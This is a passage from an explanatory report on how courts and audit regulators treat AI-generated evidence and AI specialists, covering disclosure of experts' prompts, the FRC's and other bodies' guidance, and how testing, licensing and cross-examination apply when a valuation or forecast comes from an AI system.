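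The May draft is still useful as a list of questions. A judge would consider whether the training data suit the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps or deletes, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. Normally a human expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced its result. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can describe the training and show that the error rate is low, for example through validation studies. Ortmann set much the same condition for relying on AlphaFold2.

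Meanwhile, courts can use existing rules to examine how a human expert used AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a case against Shell in which a judge ordered one side to hand over its expert's AI prompts, on the ground that they were part of the expert's method. That order is on hold pending review. In a Texas case about a factory explosion, an engineer hired by 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". People without engineering expertise could see what was wrong with that request. The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M, though nobody can tell how much the chats influenced the verdict.

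Other jurisdictions are also moving towards disclosure of AI use. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council has recommended that experts declare any AI use that shapes the substance of their reports, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). Ontario's proposed rules would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

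### AI output as audit evidence

Audit regulators have so far preferred guidance to new rules. The most detailed is *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Under this guidance, audit firms can use a language model even though they usually can't see its training data or inner workings, but they may need to test its output more. The tests should cover typical cases, unusual ones and known weaknesses. A third party's assurance can help, but a firm may still want to run its own tests on its intended task and repeat them after an important update.

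The FRC accepts a higher risk of faulty output from a tool if using it makes the whole audit safer. Suppose 40 of a company's 2,000 leases contain an unusual clause. A tool that reads every lease and catches 90% of these clauses will find 36, while an auditor who reads 100 leases perfectly will find two on average. The tool's result for any one lease is less certain than the auditor's, and the firm must not overstate how certain it is.

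Someone with the right competence must still review the output, and for some tasks that means a specialist. In one example from the FRC's guidance, an AI tool summarises the minutes of board meetings, and the auditor must read the minutes as well. The FRC also suggests that a tool could explain its output by showing its chain of thought and the information it considered. References to that information are useful because the auditor can look them up, but Levy and colleagues' experiment suggests that the chain of thought is less useful.

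In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid on AI in companies' financial reporting and in audits (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the IAASB published the first of four guides on AI tools in November, but the guide adds no requirements. The board has also proposed stronger general requirements on whether the information auditors use is relevant and reliable.

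### What carries over to an AI producer

The requirements about the work itself apply almost unchanged to AI. If an AI system values the warehouse, the auditor can measure the floor area, look up the comparable sales and ask what justifies the 6.4% figure, as with a human valuer. It still makes sense to agree beforehand who will test the data, assumptions and methods, and to check the result against everything else the auditor knows.

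When the specialist is an AI system, the auditor has to check objectivity by looking at whoever wrote the system's instructions, since that person might own shares in the company, and at whether the company used the same model for its own valuation.

A licence means much less for an AI system, even one that passes the valuers' exam. The exam is designed for people, who usually have other abilities if they do well on it, and a professional body can discipline a member who later does careless work. Tests on warehouses with known sale prices are a better substitute, but they apply only to the version tested. Human valuers also have a reason to be careful with every valuation, because they could be sued or struck off. An AI system has no career or savings to lose, so professional liability gives it no such reason.

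Cross-examination also loses most of its value when the specialist is an AI system. A human witness is under oath, remembers doing the work and has to stand by earlier answers. An auditor or lawyer can question an AI system, but its replies are not a reliable account of what it did. They can, however, have it repeat the valuation a hundred times with one fact changed. If they change the warehouse's distance from the nearest motorway to 50 miles and the valuation stays at £5 million, the system has probably ignored the location. This test works less well on a human valuer, who would remember the first answer and guess the purpose of the second question.

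The developer can replace some of what is missing by explaining how it trained and tested the system and by accepting legal liability, but it usually knows nothing about this warehouse or this run. The operator, who set the task, knows the data, instructions and system version, and can answer for those. Neither can necessarily say whether 6.4% is right, so the auditor needs a qualified valuer who has examined the evidence for the rate and is willing to defend it as their own opinion. A signature alone isn't enough, because someone can sign a report they haven't checked.

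For the sales forecast, the manager is both operator and reviewer. If the directors ask about the order for more chairs, the manager can answer for the sales data, the instructions and the hotel chain's orders, and a statistician who has checked the formula can answer for the margin of error.
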